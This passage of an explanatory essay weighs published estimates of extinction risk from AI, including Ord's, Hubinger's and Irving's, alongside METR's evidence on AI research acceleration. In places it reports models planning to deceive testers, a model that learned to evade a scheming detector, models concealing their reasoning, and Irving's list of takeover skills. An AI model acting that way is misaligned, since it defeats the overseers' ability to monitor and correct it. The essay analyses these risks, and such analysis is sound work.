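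The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made the academic case in 2024. They argue that an insurer can estimate the risk of an accident by counting past ones, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but estimates of extinction by AI rest on personal judgement because there are no past cases and no tested theory. In a passage that Shendruk quotes, they say that forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. They also think a good record on other questions helps little. A forecaster who says 1% when the real chance is one in 10,000 loses almost nothing in an ordinary scoring system, so even a superforecaster could be exaggerating rare dangers a hundredfold without anyone finding out.

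People can choose which past cases to compare AI with, and this is perhaps a bigger problem than a lack of cases. The history of the other great apes is alarming if AI resembles a more intelligent species, but AI may instead resemble earlier inventions, none of which has ended civilisation. Ord favours the comparison with species, and no data can show that this is the right choice.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting testable by having forecasters name a measurable event and a deadline, then waiting to see who was right. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Tim Harford (2026) observes that this is an unsatisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die. He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

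People can also give a number more weight because of who states it. Jake Gold says in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at a leading AI company assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. Shendruk calls the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that averaging many hunches only produces another hunch, and that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing through fraud, blackmail and accidents.

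These are good reasons not to treat any p(doom) as a measurement, but they count against Fodor's 0.05% as much as Ord's 10%, since nobody can call a risk negligible without being able to estimate it. Shendruk adds that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong, but this is a weak argument because nobody would be around to record a prediction that came true.

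Harford describes one attempt to get round the problem of scoring, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which Tetlock is now part of. In it, AI systems forecast disasters that AI might cause, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. People can observe the smaller losses, which may be evidence about the larger ones. The AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The approach seems an improvement for accidents and misuse, where small disasters probably become more common before large ones. It would help less with an AI that behaved well until it could win, the case Ord worries about most.

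### Order of magnitude and anchoring

The critics of p(doom) have no real answer to Ord's point that a word like "serious" does not tell readers how large a risk is. Harford accepts that some forecasts help people make decisions, though he suspects that many only make conversation or attract attention. Ord's table is useful for showing which dangers deserve the most effort. For that purpose, his estimates need only be roughly right relative to one another.

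*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, by Michael Aird, discusses how rough the estimates are. Aird welcomed Ord's table but found the factor of three in its caption surprisingly confident, and suggested that some estimates might be wrong by a factor of 10 to 50. One of his readers worked out where the three could have come from. If Ord rounded to the nearest power of ten, an estimate could be off by up to the square root of ten, about 3.2, and still round to the same power. In that case the caption means little more than that Ord believes he chose the right power of ten, which Aird doubted.

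Ord's estimate for AI could be too high by a much larger factor than it could be too low, since a 10% risk cannot be 50 times higher. If the risk were 50 times lower, it would be 0.2%, which is still twice Ord's estimate for nuclear war but far below his one in 30 for engineered pandemics. So even on Aird's wider margin, AI stays above most of the risks in Ord's table, but it may not belong at the top.

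Aird also warned that readers might anchor on Ord's figures, starting from them and adjusting too little. Learning what Ord thought had moved Aird's own views a long way, because Ord was clever and had worked on the subject for longer. To counter this, Aird wanted more estimates, and asked people to publish their "independent impressions", meaning what they would believe if they ignored everyone else's opinion. He complained that those who worry about humanity's long-term future had made many strategic decisions without first collecting and criticising such estimates.

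Aird noted that later estimates close to Ord's might confirm it or might only show that people had copied one another. This matters more now than it did in 2020. Shendruk lists 10–25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10–30% for Elon Musk, and Hinton and Hubinger also mention 10%. These people work in the same field, read the same arguments and like round numbers, so their agreement adds little to the case for one in ten. Their estimates also don't all describe the same event. Hubinger's forecast of extinction within a decade is a far more extreme claim than Ord's. Such details are easily lost, as when Shendruk quotes Hubinger correctly but then gives his deadline as 2030.

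### An outsider works through the question

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and winner of the Fields Medal, has tried to form the kind of independent impression that Aird wanted. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he used to worry more about climate change, but knew that many intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI. He had avoided the subject partly because he feared what he might feel obliged to do. He asks whether he could look his small grandson in the face if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce it.

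Gowers changed course when Jacob Tsimerman invited him to advise a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Tsimerman, also a Fields medallist, had given up mathematics research for AI safety just after receiving the medal. Gowers accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He then sorted the arguments into layers, starting at the bottom with the objections that occur to anyone who begins thinking about the problem, followed by the standard replies, the answers to those replies, and so on. He decided that nearly all his own objections had come from the bottom layer.

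Gowers's main argument had been that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anybody. He put this to Yudkowsky in a three-hour conversation in January 2025, which was recorded but never released, and suspects that Yudkowsky found it uninteresting. The argument resembles Fodor's third step, and the usual reply is that a system can seek power in pursuit of a reward, whatever one calls its inner states. The question then becomes whether developers will build systems that behave like this, which is where Garfinkel's objections begin. Gowers also read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on why superintelligent AI would kill everyone, within 24 hours, and thought it was better than its reviews had led him to expect.

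Gowers does not try to persuade readers of any particular level of risk, because he is "far too uncertain". He wants them to take the problem seriously, and to find answers to the standard replies before they dismiss it. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, whether the initial risk was 1% or 30%. The calculation does not depend on the number that Ord and his critics disagree about, but it does assume the size of the reduction, and nobody has measured how much a group of mathematicians can reduce the risk.

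## The case that one in ten is too low, and the evidence for and against it

Some people who work on AI safety think Ord's estimate is too low. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, published much higher figures in the autumn of 2026.

### Hubinger's 10% and Irving's 50%

According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, but added that Anthropic was "trying its best". He gave the estimate on social media in September, just after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned. Coxon, who had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

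Hubinger seems to base his estimate mainly on how quickly AI is advancing. A BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) makes this connection. He considered the risk from existing models low. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic has "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". If the quotation is accurate, he expects AI to become too advanced for the methods that keep today's models safe before anyone finds better ones.

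It is not entirely clear whether his figure assumes that people respond to the danger. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) describes it as the risk without proper safeguards, which would make it closer to Ord's business-as-usual estimate than to his one in ten. Tom's Hardware does not mention this condition.

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and he wants a pause in AI development now. He worked on AI at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the institute, and is now chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution.

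Irving argues that an AI would need only four skills to kill everyone, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises:

- hacking, to take over computers and move between them
- persuasion, to get people to act for it
- concealing its thoughts from people
- planning and coordination among many AI agents

He says that AI companies deliberately train their models in abilities very close to these. The list is much like the one in Ord's takeover story, and it partly answers Fodor's doubt that intelligence would bring power, since companies are building these particular skills as well as general intelligence. Whether the AI would have any reason to use the skills against people is still an open question, and Irving treats motives and human responses as separate matters.

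He chose 50%, which he does not claim is precise, to convey that several fundamental debates about AI safety remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. That is a good argument for acting before the debates are settled, but a weaker one for 50%. Ord faced the same open questions in 2020, thought that any chance of losing control between 5% and 95% was reasonable, and picked 20%. Someone who knows only that experts disagree could defend either number.

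### Different periods and different outcomes

Hubinger and Irving forecast a different event from Ord, over different periods.

| | Ord | Hubinger | Irving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Existential catastrophe, including outcomes people survive | Everyone dies | Everyone dies |
| Period | 100 years | 10 years | No end date, but decided within 2 to 10 years |
| Probability | 10% | Above 10% | About 50% |
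| Average risk per year | About 0.1% | Above 1% | None, without an end date |

If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's annual figure would be about ten times Ord's and would add up to roughly 65% over a century.

A constant annual risk is a poor model, however, because most of the danger comes when AI first becomes able to take over. If people kept control through those years, they would probably face less risk afterwards. Ord's 2026 dates imply roughly a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives within ten years. Multiplying that by his old one in five chance of losing control gives an 8% risk for that decade. Replacing the one in five with 11%, which would keep his century total at 10%, gives between 4% and 5%. Ord has not published either calculation, but on both he and Hubinger appear closer about the next ten years than the annual averages imply.

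The gap between the two estimates widens again because Hubinger's covers only extinction, while Ord's covers any existential catastrophe. Ord doubted that even a badly misaligned AI would want to kill everyone. If half of all AI takeovers left people alive but powerless, Hubinger's 10% for extinction would imply more than 20% for existential catastrophe, over a period one-tenth as long as Ord's.

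Other published numbers are even harder to compare with Ord's. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) charts a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% if companies carry on as they are. A catastrophe need not be existential, so this does not mean that the experts are twice as worried as Ord.

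Irving's figure requires disagreeing with Ord about control. Even if AI more intelligent than people were certain to arrive, a total risk of 50% would require at least a 50% chance that people lose control of it. With a 90% chance of arrival, the chance of losing control would have to be about 56%, and higher still if some AI takeovers left survivors. Anyone who accepts Ord's 20% chance of losing control can't reach a total above 20%, so evidence about timelines can at most double his estimate, unless an early arrival also makes people more likely to lose control.

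### When such AI might arrive

AI researchers have brought their forecasts forward since the survey that Ord used. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers. Their pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier. The forecast for the automation of every occupation also moved, from 2164 to 2116, but the two ways of asking still produced oddly different dates.

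The 2023 survey also asked a question that closely matches Ord's: how likely is AI to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, within 100 years? The median answer was 5%, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 14.4%. Ord's 10% lies between the two. These researchers had become more confident that the technology was coming, but the typical respondent still thought the risk was lower than Ord did. They answered before most of the progress of the last two years.

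METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It has people and AI models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some of AI's abilities were still improving exponentially. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, the longest time horizon would grow from an hour in March 2025 to a working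 year, around 2,000 hours, in late 2028.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take, including their failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

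It is less certain that the same trend holds in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from METR's measurements with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their own companies. The projected length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. If AI improved at ordinary work as fast as it does on the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months, which hardly matters to an estimate for the century. But Naam finds the gap is growing, so the delay may be much longer.

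The models did worse when METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. One task was to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A takeover would require this sort of judgement in a setting where nobody scores the work and people fight back, so long time horizons on software tasks are only indirect evidence that AI is getting close to being able to take over.

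### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most striking evidence for early dates comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, until late October 2026. They interviewed employees and studied internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up AI development. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

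Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated how quickly Anthropic's combined score on many benchmarks was rising. Since October 2025, the score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

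Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling is more dramatic than it sounds. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. She reasons in steps:

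1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which means by four to nine times.
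3. The easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra ends up at about ten times.

Anthropic's staff had informally guessed a factor of about twelve, which fits this result, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. The result is also sensitive to the starting figure. If the calculation starts from METR's 1.4 instead of 2, the first two steps give only about a threefold increase in labour.

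Cotra points out that if each improvement in AI sped up the next, simple extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. That acceleration depends on whether AI's improvements to itself are large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding more, even with no extra computing power.

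In July, before METR published its findings, Ord had raised similar doubts about AI's research judgement and the possibility that progress would level off. METR's assessment does not settle the first. Davidson allows that the speed-up may come from greater help with programming than he had expected. Models that cannot design a useful test are still some way from running a research programme. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But one year of fast progress at one company is too little to show that none will appear.

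Mowshowitz says that progress at this rate is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, an influential forecast of very rapid AI development, and that METR's report moved many people towards shorter timelines. Their new forecasts are based on the report, so they are not independent support for it.

Simple extrapolation suggests an arrival in 2027, while Ord's median date is 2038. Both dates are early in the century that Ord's estimate covers, so both support a first factor far above 50%. The difference between them matters much more for Hubinger's ten-year forecast. It also matters for the second factor, because an arrival in 2027 would leave hardly any time for alignment research or a treaty.

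### Whether people would keep control

Nobody can measure the second factor directly, because no existing system can take over. Scribner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for this. To take over, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is reassuring about the July 2026 models but says very little about the safety of later ones. People could not count on a system being too weak to cause a catastrophe if it were able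 to take over, so they would have to rely on its training and the safeguards around it.

Developers cannot train a model on a real opportunity to take over the world. They have to train it in ordinary situations and hope that its good behaviour carries over, so the second factor depends heavily on how far alignment training generalises. OpenAI's attempt to train scheming out of a model only taught it to avoid the detector, which suggests that good behaviour may not carry over. That model was too weak to do much harm, but a more capable one would presumably be better at passing such checks.

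Poor generalisation alone does not justify Irving's 50%, because humanity loses control only if a misaligned system is also deployed and people fail to stop it. If there is a 70% chance that the first AI able to take over is misaligned, and people would fail to contain it three times in ten, the second factor is 21%, close to Ord's. If they would fail eight times in ten, it is 56%, enough for Irving's total. Research on alignment training concerns the 70% figure, but no test of a model can show how governments and companies would react to a dangerous system.

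### Understanding of values and readable reasoning

Ord has counted language models' grasp of human values and their readable reasoning as good luck, and both are relevant to the second factor.

A system able to take over would presumably understand people's values better than today's models do. But it would also need that understanding to manipulate people, and persuasion is on Irving's list of dangerous skills. Understanding people's values lowers the second factor only if training also makes the system care about them. Ord had named this as the remaining problem in 2024.

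If people can read a system's reasoning, they may discover bad intentions before the system acts on them. Researchers have already caught models planning to deceive their testers by reading their reasoning. This could be very useful with a system able to take over, because people would not have to guess its goals from its behaviour. Irving thinks the advantage is already fading, and says the newest and most capable models increasingly conceal their thoughts. A developer could also lose it by choosing a faster design that does not reason in words. Somebody also has to read the reasoning and act on what it reveals, even if that means giving up a lead over competitors.
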